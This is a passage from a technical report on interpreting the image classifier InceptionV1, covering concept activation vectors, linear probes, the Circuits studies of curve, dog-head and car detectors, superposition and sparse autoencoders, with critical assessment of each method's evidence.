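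Each network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it could classify from the photograph alone. They then fitted one CAV for the photographs of each class and one for the captions. For the captions, they used images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

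For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks, and so was the TCAV score for the photograph. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption, but both measures rose as the captions became less reliable. The scores were therefore consistent with the networks' behaviour, at least in these two classes.

This is the strongest evidence that TCAV measures something real, because it checks TCAV against an intervention, removing the captions. But the test is rough, because a network that could use either the photograph or the caption would lose no accuracy without captions, even if they strongly influenced it when present. Swapping in wrong captions at test time would have shown that influence directly. A word at the bottom of a picture is also much easier to separate from the rest of the image than "striped" is from "zebra".

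In the same experiment, 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and rated how important the photograph and the caption were. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Kim and colleagues count this in TCAV's favour, but they didn't test how well people interpret TCAV scores, so they compared people's interpretations of saliency maps with TCAV's raw output.

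### Between a probe and an intervention

TCAV goes further than a probe because it takes the later layers into account. If the direction for "striped" had no effect on those layers, S would be zero however accurate the probe was. The score is a local sensitivity, which describes how the logit would respond to a vanishingly small step from the current activations. Kim and colleagues call TCAV a perturbation method, but it is not a causal intervention, because the calculation doesn't change the photograph or move the activations by a measurable amount.

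TCAV measures the effect of a small change in activations, which can differ from the effect of a large one. Suppose stripes add min(s, 1) to the zebra logit, where s is the strength of the striped direction. This contribution grows until s = 1 and then stays at 1. For a photograph with s = 2, the derivative is zero, so TCAV doesn't count it as a positive case, but removing the stripes would lower the logit by 1. TCAV could therefore miss the influence of stripes in the photographs where they are clearest.

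Testing larger steps would solve this problem but not a second one. The direction that best separates two sets of photographs may differ from the direction in which the activations move when stripes appear.

### How much does a CAV depend on the photographs and the layer?

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much a CAV changes when only the random photographs change. They used Inception v3, not InceptionV1, with 60 concept photographs and 30 different random sets. CAVs from trained classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.34, or an angle of about 70 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the CAVs do share something, but the striped direction is poorly defined. CAVs computed by subtracting averages had a similarity of 0.80, partly because the average of the concept photographs is the same every time.

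Nicolson and colleagues examined CAVs in ResNet-50 and in small networks trained on artificial images. They did not test InceptionV1, but their arguments apply to any network of this kind. The first is about whether a CAV at one layer can mean the same thing as a CAV at the next.

Two CAVs from different layers have the same effect only if adding the first at the earlier layer changes the later layer's activations by exactly the second, for every photograph. A ReLU between the layers is enough to prevent this. Adding 1 to a value of 2 before the ReLU raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single step at the later layer matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible only if the layers in between compute the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step along the CAV, which a trained network is very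 unlikely to do.

TCAV scores for the same concept can therefore differ between layers. In ResNet-50, probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested. At the last of these layers, stripes appeared to raise the scores for tiger and leopard, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes. Across 6 classes and 16 concepts, the influence of a concept on a class mostly had the same sign across layers, but in 14% of cases at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign from the rest. Kim and colleagues did well to test every module of InceptionV1, since a result from mixed4c alone could be misleading.

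The second problem is that a CAV may also represent concepts other than the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise classes including striped triangles. "Red" had a high TCAV score for that class, even though colour is not part of its definition. Every red example also showed triangles, so the CAV's linear classifier could not separate the two concepts.

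They conclude that the score for red is misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably didn't use colour. This doesn't quite follow. Everything red was a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake. Testing it on a striped red square would show whether it does. The same doubt applies to any pair of concepts that always appear together in a network's training photographs.

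Probe results also depend on the negative examples. In a ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues trained to detect melanoma, probes for medical features reached only 50–65% accuracy when the negatives were random images. Using images without the feature as negatives raised this to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar pairs, probably because they shared negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

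Finally, a CAV can depend on where the concept appears. It has separate weights for each position, so if all the example photographs have stripes in the middle, the large weights will be there too. Researchers can check for this by plotting a map of the length of the CAV's weights at each position. Sometimes the dependence is informative. In a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from chance. For a concept that isn't tied to a position, randomly flipping the example images reduces the dependence. In the melanoma network, this also made probes for dark borders more accurate.

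### How many units does a concept need?

A CAV can use every unit in a layer, but a few might be enough. Fong and Vedaldi tested this in *Net2Vec* (2018) with Broden's labelled images. For each concept, they fitted a linear classifier on averaged activations, then fitted a new one using only the units with the largest weights. In a second task, they combined units to mark which parts of an image belong to the concept, as Network Dissection does with single units.

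The counts come from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units. Accuracy at detecting whether a concept is present stopped improving at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. The best number of units for outlining a concept was 8 for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 88% of concepts in detection and 76% in outlining. Most of the exceptions had very few training images or covered a tiny part of the picture.

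So a direction found by deliberate search usually matches a concept better than any single unit does. The earlier comparison with random rotations had left this possibility open. Some of the 50 units may help only because they respond to things that accompany the concept, such as grass around sheep, so the result doesn't show that AlexNet stores each concept in 50 units.

Fong and Vedaldi also tested InceptionV1, but only at mixed5b and mixed4e, and they give no unit counts for it. In the networks trained with labels, including InceptionV1, combining units improved performance two to four times, apparently on the outlining task. Mixed5b did worse than the last convolutional layer of the VGG network because mixed5b's 7×7 grid is too coarse for drawing outlines. Mixed4e has a 14×14 grid, like VGG's layer, and did better than VGG. The difference doesn't reflect how well the units represent concepts,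 which is a good reason not to compare layers by a single score.

In AlexNet, the direction for a concept also depended on the task, even within the same layer. The directions closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the task was outlining the dog, and "muzzle" and "paw" when the task was detecting whether a dog was present. Outlining a dog means marking its whole body, which looks a lot like other animals' bodies, whereas a muzzle anywhere in the image is enough to show that a dog is there.

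### New labels for the last layer

Another way to learn what a layer contains is to train a linear classifier on its activations for categories the network wasn't trained on. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) did this with the averaged activations just before the final layer, which in InceptionV1 come from mixed5b. It compared 16 networks, including several from the Inception family, on 12 datasets, which included food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. Networks that did better on ImageNet also had features that worked better for the new categories, with a correlation of 0.99.

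This result holds only for networks trained in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues first used weights that other groups had published, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to training settings that were common for Inception networks:

- dropout
- auxiliary classifiers
- label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class
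- batch normalisation without a learned scale for each channel

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But their combined effect on the new categories was about as large as the difference between the worst and best of the 16 networks, whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%.

The original InceptionV1 used two of the four, auxiliary classifiers and dropout. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* describes dropout as essential. The network's mixed5b activations may therefore be less useful for new categories than its ImageNet accuracy suggests. This is an inference from related networks, because Kornblith and colleagues retrained every network with their own settings and didn't test Google's original weights.

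The auxiliary classifiers may make the ImageNet classes easier to read at mixed4a and mixed4d, but they appear to make other properties harder to read at the last layer. This is possibly because a network trained to group photographs by class discards differences within a class. If so, a probe for car models might do poorly at mixed5b more because of how the network was trained than because of the limits of its design.

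### The missing layer-by-layer probe

There seems to be no published study that fits probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes at each module of InceptionV1. Alain and Bengio did this for Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and Kim and colleagues probed every module of InceptionV1, but only for selected concepts. Accuracy probably rises with depth in InceptionV1 too, but nobody appears to have measured how steeply, or whether it jumps at the modules with auxiliary classifiers.

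The experiment would take little compute. With activations averaged over the grid, the largest of the nine probes would have about a million weights, and a single pass over the photographs would provide the data for all of them. Only the end of the curve, at mixed5b, is roughly known, because a new probe there should come close to the 10.07% top-5 error of InceptionV1's final layer.

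## What can be read from InceptionV1's weights?

Probes and pictures describe what a layer's units respond to, but not how the network computes those responses, which depends on the weights. The Circuits researchers at OpenAI argued that people can read weights much like a program once they know what the units at both ends of a connection respond to. Their best example is a family of ten units in mixed3b that respond to curves. They understood these units well enough to write a working substitute by hand. They explained much less of the rest of the network, and they were usually the only people who judged their explanations.

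Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares the weights to a compiled program whose source code never existed. A reader can learn almost nothing from a weight between two channels identified only by number. But if the reader knows that the earlier channel responds to a dog's head facing right and the later one to a head with a neck, it makes sense that the positive weights are on the side where the head should be.

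### Three claims and how they could fail

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks:

- **Features.** Networks consist of features, which correspond to directions and often to single units, and people can understand them.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

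"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims about neural networks speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survived, but the third, that cells form in a similar way to crystals, was badly wrong.

*Zoom In* proposes testing the claim about circuits by changing a circuit's weights. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens. The claim would fail if such edits regularly had effects that couldn't be predicted from the explanation.

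The claim about features would be doubtful if careful study showed that most units respond to nothing anyone can describe, or if the best examples were mistaken, for instance if the supposed curve detectors responded to something that merely accompanies curves. But the claim is hard to refute completely because it allows a feature to be a combination of units. When a single unit makes no sense, a defender can always reply that the feature is some combination of units instead.

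Universality is easier to test, since one can train another network and compare the two. The claim would fail if other networks had different features, or computed the same features differently. Olah and colleagues point out that correlated units in two networks aren't enough to confirm it. A unit that detects fur texture and one that detects dogs' bodies would be active in many of the same photographs.

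### The first five layers

In 2020, Olah's team published a survey that sorts the 1,056 units in the layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b into families. The researchers classified each unit by looking at its picture, photographs that activate it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after.

| Layer | Units | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | edges at one angle, contrasts between two colours |
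| conv2d1 | 64 | edges regardless of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | larger curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, parted fur |

Most units in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at a particular angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond when two nearly opposite colours meet. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, these two families make up 85% of the units. Both are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks. The survey suggests this is because training signals didn't reach the early layers well, as the network predates techniques such as batch normalisation.

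The step from conv2d0 to conv2d1 is simple enough to follow completely. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite weights, so if one computes g before its ReLU, the other computes −g. An edge that is dark on the left might give g = 3, and the same edge with the colours swapped g = −3. A unit in conv2d1 that adds the two outputs gets

max(0, g) + max(0, −g) = |g|

which is 3 in both cases. It therefore responds to the edge whichever side is dark.

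Some units detect the absence of a feature. For example, the large weights of a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are almost all negative and connect it to units that respond to colours, so any strong colour turns it off. In the same layer, small circle detectors have positive weights for short curves arranged around a ring.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the researchers understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If the 80% refers to the units in the table, that would be about 845 of them.

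These numbers mostly measure the researchers' confidence. They wrote whole articles about some units and looked at others for a few minutes. According to the survey, some families are only convenient groupings, and many units in mixed3b don't fit any family because they respond partly to animal body parts and partly to many other things.

Different methods can also give a unit different labels. Network Dissection, which compares units with labelled images, gives "cat" as the best match for unit 372 of mixed3b, while the survey describes the unit as a detector of whiskers pointing left. Both labels could be accurate, since whiskers in an image usually belong to a cat.

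### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the ten curve units of mixed3b in *Curve Detectors*. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They chose curve detectors because these are only modestly more complex than edge detectors, whose existence hardly anyone disputes, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in its own range of orientations.

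The experiments on curve detectors were meant to show that curves cause the units to respond, that many kinds of curve do so, that the units have no other important function, and that together they cover all orientations. Different experiments address each claim.

Every picture optimised to activate these units shows a curve, even when the optimisation also rewards differences between the pictures. This supports the claim that curves cause the units to activate, though only for their strongest activations.

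Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs across unit 379's whole range of activation, because many of those that activate it most strongly show clocks and could alone suggest a clock detector. The unit is active in about 11% of cases. Strong activations come from clear curves in the right orientation, and weak ones from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines and images without arcs tend to give values near zero before the ReLU. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees off.

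Cammarata also sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the activations. His labels matched the strongest activations well. But strong activations are very rare, and he could see no curve in most of the images that activated the unit weakly.

Whether this matters depends on how much weight weak activations deserve. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 at 10% of positions and 500 at 1%. The weak activations are ten times as common, but they contribute 1 to the unit's average activation, while the strong ones contribute 5. Measured by contribution to average activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation.

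That leaves 45% for other images. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed, partly because he began to see afterimages. To check, they multiplied each activation in mixed3a by its weight to unit 379 and turned the result into a picture. For many of the images labelled as having no curve, these pictures showed subtle curves.

This is suggestive, but the method might find curves too easily. It draws whatever the relevant units in mixed3a respond to, and many of those respond to short lines and curves. A random texture that activated a few of them could produce a picture containing a faint curve. The experiment makes a second function for unit 379 less likely, but it doesn't show how much of the 45% is due to real curves.

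Drawn curves let researchers vary one property at a time. The best ones activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and their orientation and curvature resembled those in the unit's picture. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled made little difference. The units also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and somewhat even to straight edges in a narrow range of angles.

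Given this tolerance, the units might respond to any shape in the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested corners made of two straight lines. A corner activated a unit most when it looked most like the preferred curve, and rounding it off increased the activation further. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

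When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, that detector's activation fell and the next one's rose. Plotted against the angle, the activations form a row of overlapping bumps. The row has gaps, and units that respond to curves in two orientations fill them only partly. Gorton later found the missing orientations in combinations of units.

**Later layers.** The curve detectors have strong connections to units in mixed4a that respond to spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Photographs show that one of these, unit 406, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. A tilted rim contains curves in several orientations, which explains why the unit responds to upward curves and also to curves at two seemingly unrelated angles.

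No single experiment is decisive, but the experiments have different weaknesses. For example, the drawings are unlike photographs, and the labels for the photographs came from one person. It would be hard to explain all the results if the units detected something other than curves. It is less certain that detecting curves is all they do.

### How earlier units build a curve detector

The activation of a curve detector is max(0, z), where z depends on the activations in mixed3a:

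z(i, j) = b + Σ W_c(x, y) × a_c(i + x, j + y)

Here a_c(i, j) is the activation of unit c at position (i, j), and b is a constant. The sum runs over the 256 units of mixed3a and over offsets x and y from −2 to 2. W_c is the 5×5 grid of weights from unit c to the later unit. A positive weight means that activity in unit c at that offset raises the later unit's activation.

When an earlier curve detector has the same orientation as the later unit, the grid of weights between them contains a curve of positive weights surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative, so the later unit adds up evidence for small curves at every point along a larger one. When the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where they match better. Line detectors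 also contribute.

Curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. The negative weights probably explain why curve detectors in mixed3b don't have them. Suppose each earlier detector outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. A later unit with a weight of 1 on one detector and −1 on the detector for the opposite curve gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the first detector's preferred curve. For the opposite curve it gets 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the echo disappears.

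When the orientation of the later detector changes, the pattern of weights rotates with it. Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance, and it reduces the number of weight patterns to understand. Ten earlier and ten later detectors with evenly spaced orientations form 100 pairs, but if only the angle between the two detectors matters, there are only ten patterns.

The researchers calculate the grids of weights they examine, which are not stored in the network. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, 1×1 filters compress the 256 incoming channels to 32, followed by a ReLU and then the 5×5 filters. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights together, which gives only an approximation because it ignores the ReLU between them.

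For example, suppose one of the 32 channels computes max(0, p − q) from two activations p and q, and the 5×5 filter multiplies it by 2. The combined weights are 2 for p and −2 for q. With p = 1 and q = 3, they give a contribution of −4, but the actual contribution is 0. The combined weights can therefore exaggerate how strongly one unit suppresses another. *Zoom In* mentions the omitted ReLU in a note, while *Curve Detectors* treats z as a linear function of mixed3a. The curved pattern of positive weights is too regular to be a side effect of omitting the ReLU, but the exact strength of the negative weights is less certain.

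### Writing the weights by hand

If the explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to build a curve detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by choosing the weights of a new network instead of training it. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at InceptionV1's. Olah described the result as a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers.

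The hand-written network follows the same steps as the trained one. Gabor filters combine into simple lines, which combine into longer lines and small curves, and then into the final curve detectors. At each step, positive weights run along the shape that the later unit should detect. Shah puts the circuit at around 50,000 parameters and estimates that equivariance reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters.

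*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves. The two sets respond in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations, but Shah notes that the hand-written detectors are less robust to changes in colour and texture.

The match on drawn curves is impressive evidence that the researchers had a workable method for detecting curves, since they couldn't have chosen the weights from a vague explanation. But it doesn't measure how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the chosen weights in place. Different weights can produce similar responses, so the case that InceptionV1 itself works this way also depends on the patterns in its trained weights.

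The hand-written version fails with colour and texture, which the trained detectors handle, so some of the connections it leaves out or simplifies are probably useful.

### Dog heads and cars

Two circuits in later layers show how the same approach works for whole objects. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and many units respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, one group of units responds to dog heads facing left and another to dog heads facing right. Each group has negative weights to the other. A later unit has positive weights from both groups and responds to heads facing either way.

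In a much simplified version, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. The two groups compute max(0, L − R) and max(0, R − L), and the final unit adds them to get |L − R|. This unit responds strongly to a head facing either way and weakly when the evidence for both directions is equal, so a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts should activate it less than a real head. InceptionV1 also has direct connections that bypass the two groups, so the real behaviour is less clear-cut.

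The positions of the weights fit this account. Units that detect a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the correct side. In the final step, the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, which puts the snout in the same place for both.

Olah also reports a direct test, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slide gives no error rates, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether accuracy on animals facing left also fell.

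The second circuit produces unit 447 of mixed4c, the suspected car detector from the start of this report. *Zoom In* links it to units 237, 491 and 373 of mixed4b, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels respectively. The weights are positive for windows at the top of the 5×5 grid and for wheels at the bottom. Given these weights, an upside-down car should activate the unit less than an upright one, which a simple experiment could check.

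The next layer, mixed4d, has no unit dedicated to cars. Unit 447 connects to several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

Superposition makes weights much harder to read. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can interpret or adjust one of them separately. By 2023 Olah considered this the main obstacle to the whole approach, because unnoticed behaviour could be hidden in such mixtures.

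### Hand-picked units, unexplained weights

The ten curve detectors are fewer than 0.2% of the roughly 5,800 units in the network's layers, and the researchers chose them because they were promising. The analysis also depended heavily on manual work. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), a paper by outside researchers, says that Cammarata and colleagues discovered manually that the detectors vary by orientation.

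Cammarata and colleagues reply that they wanted to settle whether at least one such family exists beyond simple edge detectors. A favourable example is enough for that, but we can't infer from it how many other units would hold up equally well.

A family of units in mixed3a shows that researchers can find features they didn't expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes these units, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. They often respond at the edges of objects, but also where the level of detail changes without an edge. The units confused the researchers at first. Shah notes that people might have predicted curve detectors in advance, but researchers found these units only through interpretability work.

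A more serious problem is that much remains unexplained. By Olah's count, the team didn't yet understand about 7,000 of 10,000 neurons well. Even for the curve detectors, *Zoom In* acknowledges many small weights whose role is unclear. Small weights can matter in large numbers, since 1,000 weights of 0.01 can contribute as much as ten weights of 1. Each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 combined weights to mixed3a, so the small ones could add up in this way.

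The hand-written detectors partly answer this objection, since they show that the main pattern is enough to detect drawn curves. *Zoom In* offers no such reconstruction for most circuits in the network, including those for dogs and cars.

The researchers also judged their own work. They named the families, decided which units counted as understood, and labelled the images. Hiding the activations from the labeller was sensible, but Cammarata already knew what unit 379 was supposed to detect. It would have been better if several outsiders had labelled the same images.

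Olah and colleagues reply by appealing to the standards of natural science. A claim about a small circuit is specific enough for others to test by changing the weights, which are public. They also argue, convincingly, that their evidence for curve detectors meets the standards of neuroscience, where researchers routinely identify cells by their responses to drawn shapes and rotated images.

The case is less convincing for the thousands of other units. Cammarata and colleagues say that people can usually understand the basics of a family of units at a glance, from pictures and photographs. But in the 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs, people who had seen such examples did only slightly better than people who had seen none. A quick look may be enough to choose a useful name, but it may be much less reliable for predicting what a unit does.

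In his 2023 talk, Olah answered a sceptical question by saying that the pictures are only variable names, while the weights define what each unit computes. A reader who doubts the name "wheel" can examine how earlier units build the wheel detector, and continue back to the pixels. This is a good answer in principle, but the path from a car detector in mixed4c to the pixels passes through seven earlier layers, some of which contain units that nobody has explained.

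### Do similar features appear in other networks?

Olah and colleagues reported seeing curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19, Inception v3 and residual networks. They also saw some of these low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. These observations didn't come from a systematic comparison.

InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues found this in curve detectors from many networks and had several explanations, none clearly better than the others. Many methods of detecting curves would probably lack this quirk, so finding it repeatedly suggests that the networks have more in common than the ability to detect curves.

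Neuroscientists found related evidence before the Circuits articles appeared. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *‘Artiphysiology’ reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested the units of a trained image classifier as if they were brain cells. Some units responded to the curvature of a shape's boundary much as cells do in V4, an area of the monkey visual cortex. The group had no stake in the Circuits claims, so its results are a useful independent check on whether such features exist.

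The most demanding test so far involves vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding filters across it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined three of these networks. Single units in vision transformers are often hard to interpret, so the study used sparse autoencoders to find directions, and its researchers labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand.

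The second layer of a transformer trained to classify images contains features that each respond to curves at a particular angle. In a repeat of the orientation test from *Curve Detectors*, these features together covered the full range of angles. The transformer's design is very different from InceptionV1's, so curve detectors can't be just a product of Inception modules or of convolution.

The 2025 study also dealt better with the problem of researchers judging their own work. Raters, including 16 people from outside the field, scored how interpretable features and single units were without knowing which was which. Both the researchers and the outsiders found the features more interpretable than the units in every layer. These ratings show that people could make sense of the examples, but don't test whether each label correctly predicts a feature's response to new images.

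There is much less evidence that circuits recur. Confirming it for curves would require showing that other networks also build curve detectors from detectors for smaller curves and lines, with weights that rotate in the same way. The transformer study traces connections between features in different layers, but it averages each feature over the whole image. Averaging makes the connections easier to follow but removes the spatial pattern that made the curve circuit readable in InceptionV1.

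## What do sparse autoencoders find that single units miss?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. In InceptionV1, SAEs have revealed curve detectors at orientations that no single unit covers and split several mixed units into parts that are easier to name. Most of this evidence is selected examples from two researchers, Liv Gorton and Matthew Bozoukov. Work on other networks suggests that the directions an SAE finds depend partly on how it was trained.

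### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, like the cat-and-car unit 55 of mixed4e. The idea is that a layer may store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose a layer has only two units and stores three features with these directions:

- dog: (1, 0)
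- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit represents only one feature, because the first changes for all three and the second rises for cars and falls for boats. A photograph of a dog gives the activation vector (1, 0), whose strengths along the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next layer computes these strengths as weighted sums and applies a ReLU, it gets 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the dog feature exactly.

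A dog and a car together give (0.5, 0.87), from which the next layer computes 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It detects the right features, but at half strength. If all three features appear at once, they cancel out to (0, 0). The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths f into fewer activations x and then recover the list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the compression as x = Wf and the recovery as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b). When many features were present at once, the networks stored the most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions.

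A layer of InceptionV1 has many more units than the two in the example. A space of n dimensions can fit at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n. The details must differ from the example, though, because InceptionV1's activations can't be negative.

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the units. For example, if two features have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features. The random rotations of AlexNet described earlier produced mixtures of this kind. Unit 55 therefore doesn't prove that mixed4e has more features than units.

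Polysemantic units blocked the unit-by-unit study of InceptionV1, because a single weight between two of them represents many relationships at once. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped either to train networks without such units or to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features. SAEs are an attempt at unfolding.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates each activation vector x as

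x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its strength and b is a constant vector. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes all the strengths in one step, f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), so they are never negative. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Training adjusts both to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, use this form for vision networks. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. An SAE could evade the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, Gorton multiplies each strength by the length of its direction.

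The two-unit layer shows why the penalty helps. An SAE could reconstruct the layer perfectly by copying the units, using one feature for each unit's positive values and another for its negative values. The car vector (−0.5, 0.87) would then need two features, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. An SAE with a direction for cars needs only one feature, with strength 1, which lowers the penalty to λ. Training therefore favours the directions for dogs, cars and boats, even without labels.

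The penalty also distorts the strengths. If x lies exactly along one direction of length one with strength a, the best f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. The SAE underestimates every such feature and sets any weaker than λ/2 to zero.

A k-sparse autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each activation vector. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed using k-sparse autoencoders on language models and also discusses dead features, which rarely activate and so waste part of the SAE.

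### How does this differ from a linear probe?

A linear probe finds the direction that best predicts a given label, such as "striped". An SAE finds hundreds or thousands of directions without using labels, so someone then has to interpret them by looking at images.

The two methods also fail differently. A probe can succeed on a property that has no direction of its own in the layer, as with the arbitrary groups of classes discussed earlier. An SAE can return directions that nobody can describe, and it can miss a rare concept because leaving the concept out hardly increases the average loss.

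An SAE gives each feature two directions, a row of W_e that measures the feature and a vector d_i that the feature adds to the activations. A linear probe provides only a direction for measuring. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also distinguishes these two kinds of direction in vision networks.

Researchers can combine the methods by fitting a probe to the SAE's feature strengths instead of the original activations. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does this for speech models. The decoder converts the resulting CAV into a weighted sum of the directions d_i, and the weights show which features make up the concept.

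### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained SAEs on the five layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b. For every ImageNet training photograph, the activation vectors came from ten positions, chosen with a preference for large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. To save computation, Gorton used only one branch of each Inception module. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as units:

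| Layer | Part used | Units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 768 |

Some SAE features explained units that had puzzled the Circuits researchers. In their 2020 survey, the researchers could not assign unit 44 of conv2d1 to any family. The SAE splits it into features for edges, colour contrast and brightness gradients at various angles. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE has separate features for boundaries in general and for boundaries with fur. Gorton checked features with photographs from ten equal ranges of activation, not only the highest range.

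The curve detectors provide the best evidence because the test for them was already established and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture. Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test from *Curve Detectors* on the SAE features of mixed3b. Some features closely matched the ten known units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between theirs. Presumably the new features draw on units outside the original ten, such as those that respond to curves in two orientations.

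Gorton also examined one of these "double curve" units, number 359. The SAE represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features grew.

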